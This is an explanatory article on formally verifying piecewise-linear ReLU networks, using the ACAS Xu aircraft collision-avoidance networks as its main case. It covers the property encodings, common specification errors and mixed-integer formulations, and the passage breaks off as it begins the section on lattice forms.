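# Formal verification of neural networks with lattice and piecewise-linear encodings, for collision avoidance and other safety-critical tasks

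## What is being proved, and why collision avoidance is the usual case

Formal verification of a neural network means using a computer to prove that the network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so they can't all be tested individually, and the proof has to work from the network's weights and biases. Much of the research concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), because they compute piecewise-linear functions, whose flat pieces are well suited to automated reasoning. The recurring example is aircraft collision avoidance, in which a program tracks a nearby aircraft and announces which way to turn, if at all.

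### How a ReLU network computes

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. The first layer holds the inputs. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Call the result z. A ReLU then outputs max(0, z), which is z itself when z is positive and zero otherwise. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the step from one layer's values xᵢ to the next as

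xᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ)

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights, the vector bᵢ holds the biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. In their networks the last layer omits the ReLU and outputs plain weighted sums. Training sets the weights and biases. Verification begins afterwards, when they are just fixed numbers.

Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, then two hidden ReLUs and one output. The weighted sum in the first hidden neuron is (4/3)x₁ − x₂, and in the second it is x₁ − x₂ + 1/2. For the input (1/8, 1/2) these sums come to −1/3 and 1/8, so the ReLUs output 0 and 1/8. The output neuron gives the second hidden value a weight of 1, adds 1/2, and arrives at 5/8. (It also cuts off results below 0 or above 1, which makes no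 difference here.)

Now let the input move while the first neuron stays off and the second stays on. The first is off as long as (4/3)x₁ ≤ x₂, and the second is on as long as x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1/2. Wherever both inequalities hold, the first neuron contributes nothing and the output is (x₁ − x₂ + 1/2) + 1/2, that is, x₁ − x₂ + 1. One linear function describes the network across a whole strip of the input square. ("Linear" here allows a constant term.)

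The strip is a polytope, a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. A polytope of inputs on which the network equals a single linear function is called a *region*, and that function is called a *linear piece*. At the edge of the strip, a neuron switches on or off and the network changes to another linear piece. A ReLU switches exactly where its sum is zero, so the two pieces agree along the edge and the function is continuous there, although its slope can change. A *piecewise-linear function* is a continuous function that equals one of finitely many linear functions on each part of its domain. A weighted sum of piecewise-linear functions is also piecewise-linear, and so is the larger of a piecewise-linear function and zero. Every ReLU network therefore computes a piecewise-linear function, however many layers it has.

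Two neurons with two states each allow four on-off patterns, but only three of them occur in this example. The lines where the two neurons switch meet at x₁ = 3/2, outside the permitted inputs, so no permitted input turns the first neuron on and the second off. A network with hundreds of neurons has far too many conceivable patterns to check one by one, so much of the skill in verification is in ruling patterns out without checking each of them.

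### What a verification query asks

A *verification query* is the question of whether any input in a given set makes the output violate a given property. For the strip from the example, one such property is that the output never falls below 1/2. Since x₂ ≤ x₁ + 1/2 throughout the strip, x₁ − x₂ + 1 is at least 1/2, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs there. The stronger claim that the output never falls below 3/5 is false, because the input (1/4, 3/4) lies in the strip and gives an output of exactly 1/2. An input that violates the property is called a *counterexample*.

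A real query covers many regions at once but has the same possible answers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which brought the collision-avoidance networks into verification, uses a solver to search for an input that violates the property. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the property holds. If it reports "satisfiable", it also returns the input, which an engineer can then feed to the network and inspect. In practice, the solver may also reach its time limit without an answer.

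A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that tests a million random inputs and reports "proved" when none of them fails is not sound, because an untested input could still violate the property. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. Safety-critical tasks need a sound verifier, but designers often give up completeness for speed, so the verifier sometimes answers "unknown" when the property is true.

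Even a sound and complete verifier proves or disproves only the specified property. The queries in Katz and colleagues' work concern the network's output at one instant, for one configuration of two aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of this type sanity checks. These properties should hold, but they do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over the following minute.

### Why testing leaves the question open

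The usual way to test a collision-avoidance system is to simulate many encounters. Katz and colleagues mention 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier work on this system, and consider them insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour. Even ten million test points, spread evenly over a network with five inputs, would allow only about 25 values per input, because 25 to the fifth power is a little under ten million. If one input is the distance to the other aircraft and runs from 0 to 50,000 feet, as in a simplified system that Julian and Kochenderfer built, neighbouring test values are about 2,000 feet apart. In that system, two aircraft at the same height are in a near midair collision when they are less than 500 feet apart.

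This picture slightly understates what simulation covers, because a simulated encounter passes through many states and testers can concentrate on the geometries where trouble is likely. But gaps remain between samples at any sample size, and a network can behave differently inside a gap than at its edges. Katz and colleagues also point to the known tendency of neural networks to react wrongly to slight changes in their inputs. A tester could close the gaps with a guaranteed limit on how fast the output can change between two samples, but such a limit is a claim about all inputs, so establishing it is a form of verification.

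Simulation can estimate how often near collisions happen across a realistic mix of encounters. A verification query can show that a particular fault is absent from a particular set of inputs, or find one instance of it, but it does not measure how often that instance would come up in flight.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners now carry TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that chooses its advice using hard-coded rules. Since 2009, the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a different approach called ACAS X. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, ACAS X replaces the rules with a numeric lookup table, which its designers optimise against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. Its variants include ACAS Xa for large crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned ones.

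The table comes out of a calculation that plans backwards from consequences. Designers divide the possible encounters into discrete states s, list the possible advisories a, and define a reward R(s, a) that penalises near collisions heavily and needless alerts lightly. A model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that advisory a leads from state s to state s′. The computer then fills in a score Q(s, a) for every combination by repeating the update

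Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

until the scores settle. The sum runs over all next states s′, the maximum over all next advisories a′, and γ is a discount factor that makes the process converge. A score thus counts the immediate reward of an advisory plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards. In flight, the system looks up the current state and announces the advisory with the best score. (The actual ACAS X also allows for sensor error, by averaging scores over several states the aircraft might be in.)

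For the early prototype of ACAS Xu, a state consists of seven quantities:

| Symbol | Quantity |
| --- | --- |
| ρ | distance from the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) to the intruder |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own | speed of the ownship |
| v_int | speed of the intruder |
| τ | time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
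| a_prev | previous advisory |

The prototype has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second. With 120 million states and five advisories, the table holds 600 million scores and takes up more than 2 GB. The developers had already cut it by a factor of 180, from hundreds of gigabytes, by dropping states where the scores vary smoothly.

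The two-gigabyte table would fit easily on a phone, but avionics hardware must pass slow, expensive certification, and operators would like to keep their current computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) estimate that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. They first tried simpler methods. Linear regression failed, with a typical error about as large as the spread of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table's in over 6% of states.

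A neural network did far better. Julian, Lopez and colleagues had proposed using one in 2016, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The network had about 600,000 adjustable numbers and needed 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. In many states the two best advisories have almost equal scores, so a small numerical error can swap them. During training, the researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. With this penalty the network kept 90 to 94% of the table's turning advisories, against 72 to 74% without it.

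Overall, the single network disagreed with the table in 2.02% of the 120 million states, so the aircraft would receive different advice in about 2.4 million of them. Over 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near midair collision fell from 1.546 to 1.272 in ten thousand with the network, which Julian and colleagues attribute to its smoother interpolation between grid points. This average does not show whether some of the 2.4 million changes are dangerous. The table could in principle be audited entry by entry, because between grid points it uses the nearest entry. The network can give different advice between grid points, so checking it only at the grid states would not be enough.

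Speed was the remaining obstacle, because the single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues trained a separate small network for each of the table's 45 combinations of τ and previous advisory, so that only one small network has to run for any given state. This array of networks was 3% faster than the table. At first it was less safe, with 1.846 near collisions per ten thousand simulated encounters, compared with 1.472 for an updated version of the table. After two corrections to the training data, the rate fell to 1.451, though the networks still reversed the direction of a turn somewhat more often than the table did.

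Katz and colleagues studied these 45 networks, usually called the ACAS Xu networks. Since τ and a_prev select the network, each network has five inputs (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int). It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total, and five outputs, one score per advisory. Together the 45 networks occupy less than 3 MB. Published descriptions differ on two details. Julian and colleagues describe hidden layers of 45 units, while Katz and colleagues count 300 units over six layers. The highest score marks the best advisory in the 2018 compression work, but the lowest score does in the networks that Katz and colleagues verified.

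### Why these networks suit verification, and how a road vehicle compares

The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, each a physical quantity with a unit, so the requirements are easy to write down. "The intruder is close and dead ahead" becomes a range for the distance and a range for each angle, and "the system does not announce clear of conflict" becomes a comparison between output scores. Both fit the linear form that verifiers require. The networks are large enough to be hard to verify, but not so large that verification is infeasible. Katz and colleagues report that earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The safety stakes are also obvious. Katz and colleagues proved some of their chosen properties and found counterexamples to others, which gave later researchers results to reproduce and running times to improve on.

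The networks have kept that role. *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for re-verifying networks after compression, uses all 45 as a benchmark, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites the success on them as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. Researchers keep using them partly out of habit, since a shared benchmark makes results comparable. But success on networks with 300 neurons and five inputs is weak evidence about networks a thousand times larger.

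Road vehicles are the other commonly named application, and Preto and Finger mention them alongside aircraft alerts. The consequences of an error are just as grave, but a network that reads camera images has many more inputs. Even the small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits in the MUC-G4 experiments have 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a driving camera produces far more. The requirement is a greater problem, because nobody knows how to state "a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb" as a list of linear inequalities on pixel brightness. One can state that a small disturbance of a particular image should not change the network's answer, but this is a much weaker guarantee about the car.

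A road vehicle's network is more like the ACAS Xu case when other components have already extracted distances and speeds and the network only chooses how hard to brake. It then has a handful of meaningful inputs and a requirement that can be stated in one line. The proof assumes the distances and speeds are correct, so it doesn't cover errors in perception. The same limitation applies to aircraft, but transponders and position broadcasts give them a more orderly picture than a car gets of a street. Traffic is also denser on a road. ACAS Xu scores each intruder separately and then combines the scores, which suits a few aircraft better than a junction full of cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

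### What the standardised equipment uses

Standardised ACAS X equipment uses lookup tables, not neural networks. EUROCONTROL describes the table as the component that resolves conflicts on board in real time. For ACAS Xu, the scope text of the standard's algorithm description, as reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, refers to "the process of optimizing the lookup tables".

It is less clear how much of this equipment is flying. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists ACAS Xa as permitted in American airspace, and a European Union regulation (2025) accepts it as an alternative to TCAS II on large turbine aeroplanes. But in April 2025 EUROCONTROL was still unsure when the first equipped aircraft would operate in Europe, because some components awaited approval and the supply of equipment was uncertain. ACAS Xu has had a published standard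 since December 2020, but as of April 2025 Europe had not approved it for operation.

A proof about the 45 networks therefore applies to research prototypes, which approximate an early version of a table that the standard no longer uses. Parts of ACAS X were still in development and not public, so researchers who wanted something closer to a complete system had to build their own. Julian and Kochenderfer wrote two open-source imitations, VerticalCAS for climb and descent advisories and HorizontalCAS for turn advisories, and trained ReLU networks on their tables in the same way.

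## Writing the property and the network as linear constraints

An engineer turns a requirement into a query by restating it as linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs, then writing the network as constraints that link the two. The input set can be any union of polytopes, and the property can combine linear conditions with "and" and "or", but every layer of the network has to be piecewise-linear (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*). The query contains the negation of the requirement, so a result of "unsatisfiable" means that the requirement holds.

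### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for the ACAS Xu networks. In the table, "preferred" means "has the lowest score".

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
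| 3 | Intruder dead ahead and closing | Clear of conflict is not preferred | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | Intruder dead ahead, flying the same way but slower | Clear of conflict is not preferred | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right is preferred | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | Clear of conflict is preferred | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation | Neither strong turn is preferred | 1 | Timeout |
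| 8 | As property 7, intruder behind, previous advisory weak left | Weak left or clear of conflict is preferred | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left is preferred | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away and not ahead | Clear of conflict is preferred | 1 | Proved |

The networks cover nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Properties 3 and 4 do not apply to the three networks with a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of 60 seconds or more, presumably because an intruder dead ahead is not an emergency if it will stay well above or below for another minute. Properties 5 to 10 each concern one network, so a proof of property 5 does not cover the other 44.

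The counterexample to property 8 exposed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the planned remedy was to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues considered the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they can favour another turn even when the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away. That may be harmless, but if so, property 2 was never a real requirement. An engineer who drops a property after seeing it fail needs a reason that would have been convincing beforehand, because otherwise any failure can be explained away.

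Bak and Tran (2022) observe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most research on these networks has been limited to "open-loop" properties like these ten, which do not cover the flight after an advisory.

### Property 3 in numbers

In property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet from the ownship and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. Its heading relative to the ownship is at least 3.10 radians, where π is exactly opposite. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The property sets no upper limits on the heading or speeds, so these come from the full input ranges, which end at π for the heading and 1,200 feet per second for each speed.

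These numbers correspond to the last second of an encounter. The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, and a strong turn would move the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet before they meet. A useful system has to alert much earlier, so property 3 checks for absurd behaviour. It also covers only half of the nearly head-on headings. Angles run from −π to π, so a heading slightly past π is written as a value slightly above −π, which the constraint ψ ≥ 3.10 excludes. Covering the mirror-image encounters requires a second set of inputs with ψ between −π and −3.10.

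The next step depends on which copy of the networks the engineer has downloaded. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a tutorial from the company behind MATLAB, describes two versions in circulation. One takes feet, radians and feet per second. The other belongs to the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, and takes each input x in the form (x − μ)/σ, with a fixed offset μ and scale σ. For property 3 this gives the following bounds:

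| Input | Physical range | μ | σ | Scaled range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ, distance | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| θ, angle to intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | 0 | 2π | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| ψ, intruder's heading | 3.10 to π rad | 0 | 2π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| v_own, ownship's speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| v_int, intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

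The same scaling explains the oddly precise minimum distance in property 1. The distance, 55,947.691 feet, scales to 0.6, and the speed limits of 1,145 and 60 feet per second scale to 0.45 and −0.45. Katz and colleagues seem to have chosen round numbers in scaled coordinates rather than a distance that matters to pilots.

For the output condition, number the scores y₀ to y₄, with y₀ for clear of conflict. Property 3 requires at least one of the other scores to be lower than y₀. The violation is the opposite:

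y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄

The requirement is met if any one of four alternatives holds ("y₁ is lower, or y₂ is lower, ..."), so its negation is four inequalities that must all hold together. Apart from the network itself, the query therefore consists of ten input bounds and four output comparisons. The competition version also scales all five outputs identically, which leaves the comparisons unchanged.

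Other properties are harder to encode because they involve an "or". Property 5 requires strong right to be preferred, so a violation means that clear of conflict, weak left, weak right or strong left has a lower score. Property 6 also has four output alternatives, and it adds an "or" to the inputs because "not ahead" means an angle above 0.7 radians or below −0.7. A solver that accepts only plain lists of inequalities needs 2 × 4 = 8 queries for Property 6, and the property holds only if all eight are unsatisfiable. Some tools do this splitting automatically. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, describes the splitting for Marabou, which does not accept "or".

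### Local robustness

The other common kind of property requires no knowledge of aircraft. A network is *δ-locally robust* at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

where the left side is the largest difference between x and x′ in any one coordinate. These inputs form a box around x, which takes two linear inequalities per coordinate. A violation means that some other answer beats the original one somewhere in the box, so each alternative answer gives one query.

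Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network, with δ between 0.01 and 0.1. Three points were robust at every δ they tried. The other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

A failure of robustness isn't necessarily a fault, though. Any network that gives more than one advisory has inputs on the border between two of them, where an arbitrarily small change can change the advisory. A single δ also corresponds to very different physical changes. In the scaled coordinates of the competition networks, a δ of 0.05 lets the distance change by about 3,000 feet, each angle by 18 degrees and the ownship's speed by 55 feet per second. A collision-avoidance system often should change its advice over such a range. Katz and colleagues therefore expect engineers to set the acceptable δ separately for each point.

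*Global robustness* requires that any two inputs within δ of each other produce scores within some ε of each other, so it does not depend on chosen points. The query must encode two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it ranges over the whole input space. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### How specifications go wrong

A solver checks the query as written, even if the engineer meant something else. The most dangerous mistakes make the query unsatisfiable, because the result then looks like a proof.

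If no input meets the input constraints, no input can violate the property, so the property is "proved" for every network. This can easily happen with Property 6, which covers angles above 0.7 and angles below −0.7. Joining the two ranges with "and" instead of "or" leaves no valid angle. A simple way to check for this error is to run the query once without the output condition, when the solver should return an input.

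An input set can also be non-empty even though almost none of its inputs occur in flight. Properties 1 and 2 assume an ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second or more (faster than sound at sea level) and an intruder flying at 60 feet per second or less (about 36 knots). Few encounters between unmanned aircraft and other traffic fit this description. A proof for these inputs is valid, but it is weak evidence of how the system will behave with the distant intruders it will usually meet.

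CAISAR's tutorial treats ties between scores in two different ways for property 3. According to its prose, the property holds if y₀, the score for clear of conflict, is greater than or equal to one of the other scores, so clear of conflict may tie for the lowest score. Its code negates "y₀ is minimal", which requires another score to be strictly lower, so the same tie counts as a violation. In an aircraft, the outcome of a tie would depend on how the software picks between equal scores. Unless the engineer knows that rule, the code's stricter version is safer.

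Scaling errors can cause false alarms or meaningless proofs. Property 1 limits the score for clear of conflict to 1,500. In the competition version, the outputs have an offset of 7.52 and a scale of 373.95, so the limit becomes about 3.99. If an engineer leaves it at 1,500, the solver checks whether the original score can exceed about 560,000. It will very probably report "unsatisfiable", which doesn't show that the score stays within the intended limit.

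Signs and indices need the same care. MathWorks multiplies the last layer of its networks by −1 so that the highest score selects the advisory, which reverses every comparison in the specification. Its tutorial describes the file names as giving the index of τ before that of the previous advisory, but its example uses the opposite order, with file 3_2 as the network for a previous advisory of weak right and a τ of 1 second. An engineer who follows the description will verify the network for a different situation. It can also be unclear whether a query describes the requirement or its violation. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the NNV verification toolbox, explains the output line y₁ ≤ y₂ as a requirement that the first score not exceed the second, but in a query that describes violations, the same line describes the fault.

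Some of this confusion came from the file format. VNN-LIB, the usual query language, stores the property in one file and the network in another, normally in the exchange format ONNX. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list what version 1.0 left undefined. It had no precise grammar, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. It had no way to specify whether numbers are exact reals or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use, and no formal rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users who wanted to check global robustness first had to merge two copies of the network into one file.

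Version 2.0 adds a formal grammar, number types, support for several networks and a mathematical definition of what a query means. Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in Agda, a program for checking proofs, to make sure it is internally consistent. The standard still relies on ONNX, which has no formal definition, for the meaning of the network file. A better format removes ambiguity between tools, but it offers no way to detect that an engineer chose the wrong angle.

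When the inputs are camera images, nobody can write down the input set. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to find the centre of a track made of LEGO road plates, using pictures from a small robot car. Each picture has 112 × 112 grey pixels, so the network has 12,544 inputs. The researchers used local robustness instead, which requires that the predicted centre move by at most δ if no pixel of a given photograph changes by more than ε. They acknowledge that this provides no real guarantee for pictures outside the dataset.

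The tool could not prove even the local property. For a pixel change of 0.001 on a normalised picture 112 pixels wide, it could only bound the horizontal position of the centre between 9 and 107. Bukhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. However, a loose bounding method would give equally wide limits for a stable network, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

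### The ReLU as two cases

Once the property is in linear form, the network still has to join the query. Most of it is linear already, since each weighted sum z is an equation in the values of the previous layer. The exception is the ReLU's output h = max(0, z), which is linear in each of two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide whether logical combinations of linear constraints can be satisfied, so they accept this form directly. To test such solvers, Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU as an if-then-else expression in which h equals z if z is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. One part of the solver chooses a case for every neuron. Another part checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution, and if they don't, the solver goes back and changes a choice.

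This encoding is exact and needs no prior knowledge about the neuron, but n neurons can lead to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues' solver, *Reluplex*, instead treats the ReLU as a basic relation between z and h, and chooses a case only when other steps have failed to make z and h satisfy it.

### The ReLU with a binary variable

Commercial optimisation software offers another route through *mixed-integer linear programming*. A mixed-integer linear program is a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It has no "or", so the two cases have to take a different form. Tjeng and colleagues give each neuron a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and they assume bounds l ≤ z ≤ u with l below 0 and u above it. Four inequalities then replace the ReLU:

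h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, so h ≥ 0 implies z ≥ 0. The remaining inequality, h ≤ u, is true anyway. When a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z implies z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes z ≥ l, which is also true anyway. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the pairs (z, h) that the ReLU produces.

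This equivalence depends on correct bounds. If z can exceed the stated u, the constraints exclude some valid inputs to the network, so the verifier misses any counterexample among them and can report a false property as proved.

Some neurons don't need a binary variable. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always off and h = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and h = z. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable, and they found that a large fraction of neurons are stable when the input set is small. This is one reason they could verify image classifiers with over 100,000 ReLUs, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

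The method extends to other piecewise-linear layers. Convolutions and averages are linear, and a maximum of several values requires one binary variable per candidate. A smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent has no exact encoding of this kind. The robot car's network ended in a hyperbolic tangent, which Bukhari and colleagues partly blame for the failure of two of the verifiers they tried. The four inequalities are still used for ReLUs. For example, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) applies them to networks that control a system in a feedback loop.

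### Why loose bounds slow the solver

A mixed-integer solver usually starts with a *relaxation*, a looser set of constraints that every true behaviour of the network still satisfies. Here, the relaxation lets each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program that can be solved quickly. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original query, and the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver may have to fix some binary variables at 0 or 1 and try again.

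With a free to vary between 0 and 1, the four inequalities confine (z, h) to a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge is the line

h = u(z − l)/(u − l)

The true ReLU follows the two lower edges, and the area above them is error. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 4/3, this is 4/7. In their comparison with the commercial solver Gurobi, Katz and colleagues used one very large constant M in place of both −l and u. If M is 1,000, a neuron with an input of 0 can output as much as 500 in the relaxation. This relaxation rules out very little, so the solver must try many more combinations of binary values.

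Other early encodings used the smaller constant M = max(−l, u). *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes this as fundamentally the same encoding with slightly worse bounds, but the difference in accuracy can be considerable when −l and u differ greatly. For l = −1/2 and u = 3/2, the error at z = 0 is at most 3/8 with separate bounds and 3/4 with the single constant.

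Loose bounds on one neuron also loosen the bounds on every neuron it feeds, so the looseness accumulates across layers. The simplest way to find bounds is *interval arithmetic*, which combines the worst value of each input to a neuron as if the inputs were independent. Solving a linear program for each bound is slower but gives tighter results. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for neurons not yet known to be stable.

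They also measured the effect of tight bounds by making small changes to pictures given to a handwritten-digit classifier. With bounds computed for the small box around each picture, the final search took 0.08 seconds on average and examined about two subproblems. With bounds computed for all possible pictures, it took 56 seconds and examined about 650. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) explains that tight bounds let the solver discard branches of the search more efficiently.

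### A complete query for a small network

The two-input network of Preto and Finger, which they call E, is small enough to encode in full. It also has a lattice form, a maximum of minimums of its linear pieces, but the encoding here keeps the neurons. With a name for each intermediate value, the network computes

z₁ = (4/3)x₁ − x₂ and h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1/2 and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

s = h₁ + h₂ + 1/2

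The output y is s clipped to the interval [0, 1]. The property to prove is that if x₂ − x₁ is at least 1/4, then y is at most 3/4.

The encoding needs bounds for z₁ and z₂. Over the input square, both are largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and smallest at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. This gives −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 4/3 and −1/2 ≤ z₂ ≤ 3/2, so neither neuron is stable and each needs a binary variable.

The clipping of the output needs a look too. Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, s is at least 1/2 and the lower limit never takes effect. The upper limit does take effect for some inputs. It amounts to another ReLU, because the smaller of 1 and s equals 1 − max(0, 1 − s). With r = max(0, 1 − s) and s between 1/2 and 10/3, the bounds for 1 − s are −7/3 and 1/2. The complete query is:

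| Part | Constraints |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 |
| Condition of the property | x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1/4 |
| First hidden neuron | z₁ = (4/3)x₁ − x₂, h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ (4/3)a₁, h₁ ≤ z₁ + (1 − a₁) |
| Second hidden neuron | z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1/2, h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z₂, h₂ ≤ (3/2)a₂, h₂ ≤ z₂ + (1/2)(1 − a₂) |
| Sum | s = h₁ + h₂ + 1/2 |
| Clipping | r ≥ 0, r ≥ 1 − s, r ≤ (1/2)a₃, r ≤ 1 − s + (7/3)(1 − a₃), y = 1 − r |
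| Binary variables | a₁, a₂ and a₃ are each 0 or 1 |
| Violation | y > 3/4 |

For this property, an engineer could leave out the clipping and its binary variable. The output exceeds 3/4 exactly when s does, because the upper limit of 1 only affects values above 3/4.

A short proof by hand shows that the query is unsatisfiable. Suppose x₂ ≥ x₁ + 1/4. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ is at most 3/4. For the first neuron,

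z₁ = (4/3)x₁ − x₂ ≤ (4/3)x₁ − x₁ − 1/4 = x₁/3 − 1/4 ≤ 0

and therefore h₁ = 0. For the second neuron, z₂ = 1/2 − (x₂ − x₁) ≤ 1/4, so h₂ is at most 1/4. The sum s is then at most 0 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, and so is the output.

The proof depends on the input limits. If the inputs could exceed 1, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 3.25 would satisfy the condition and give an output of 1. The bound of 3/4 is also tight, since the input (0, 1/4) gives an output of exactly 3/4. Many linear solvers accept ≥ but not >, and an engineer who writes the violation as y ≥ 3/4 will get this input back as a counterexample, although the property is true. The usual fix is to write the violation as y ≥ 3/4 + ε for some small ε > 0, which proves the slightly weaker claim that y < 3/4 + ε.

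The relaxation doesn't settle this query. With the bounds for the whole square, it allows s to reach 183/112, or about 1.63, at the input (3/4, 1), where the true value of s is 3/4. If M = 1,000 replaced the bounds of both hidden neurons, it would allow s to reach about 1,000.6.

Better bounds solve the problem. Under the condition x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1/4, x₁ lies between 0 and 3/4, and x₂ between 1/4 and 1. Interval arithmetic on these ranges still gives z₁ ≤ 3/4 and z₂ ≤ 1, because it pairs the largest x₁ with the smallest x₂, which violates the condition. A linear program can include the condition, and it finds maximums of 0 for z₁ and 1/4 for z₂. The first neuron is then always off and s cannot exceed 3/4, so the solver proves the property without trying any values of the binary variables.

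## Rewriting the network as maxima and minima of linear functions

The encodings in the previous section keep every neuron in the query. An engineer can instead eliminate the neurons by finding the linear function the network computes on each part of its input space and combining these functions with maxima and minima. The result is called a *lattice form*. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest element below both. Functions with the same inputs form a lattice if one function counts as above another when its value is at least as large at every input. The smallest function above two others is then their maximum at each input, and the largest function below them is their minimum at each input. The ReLU is already in lattice form, as max(0, z), and so is the clipping at the end of network E, as max(0, min(1, s)).

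### Why a lattice form always exists

Every piecewise-linear function f on a convex domain can be written as

f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in Sⱼ of gᵢ(x) )

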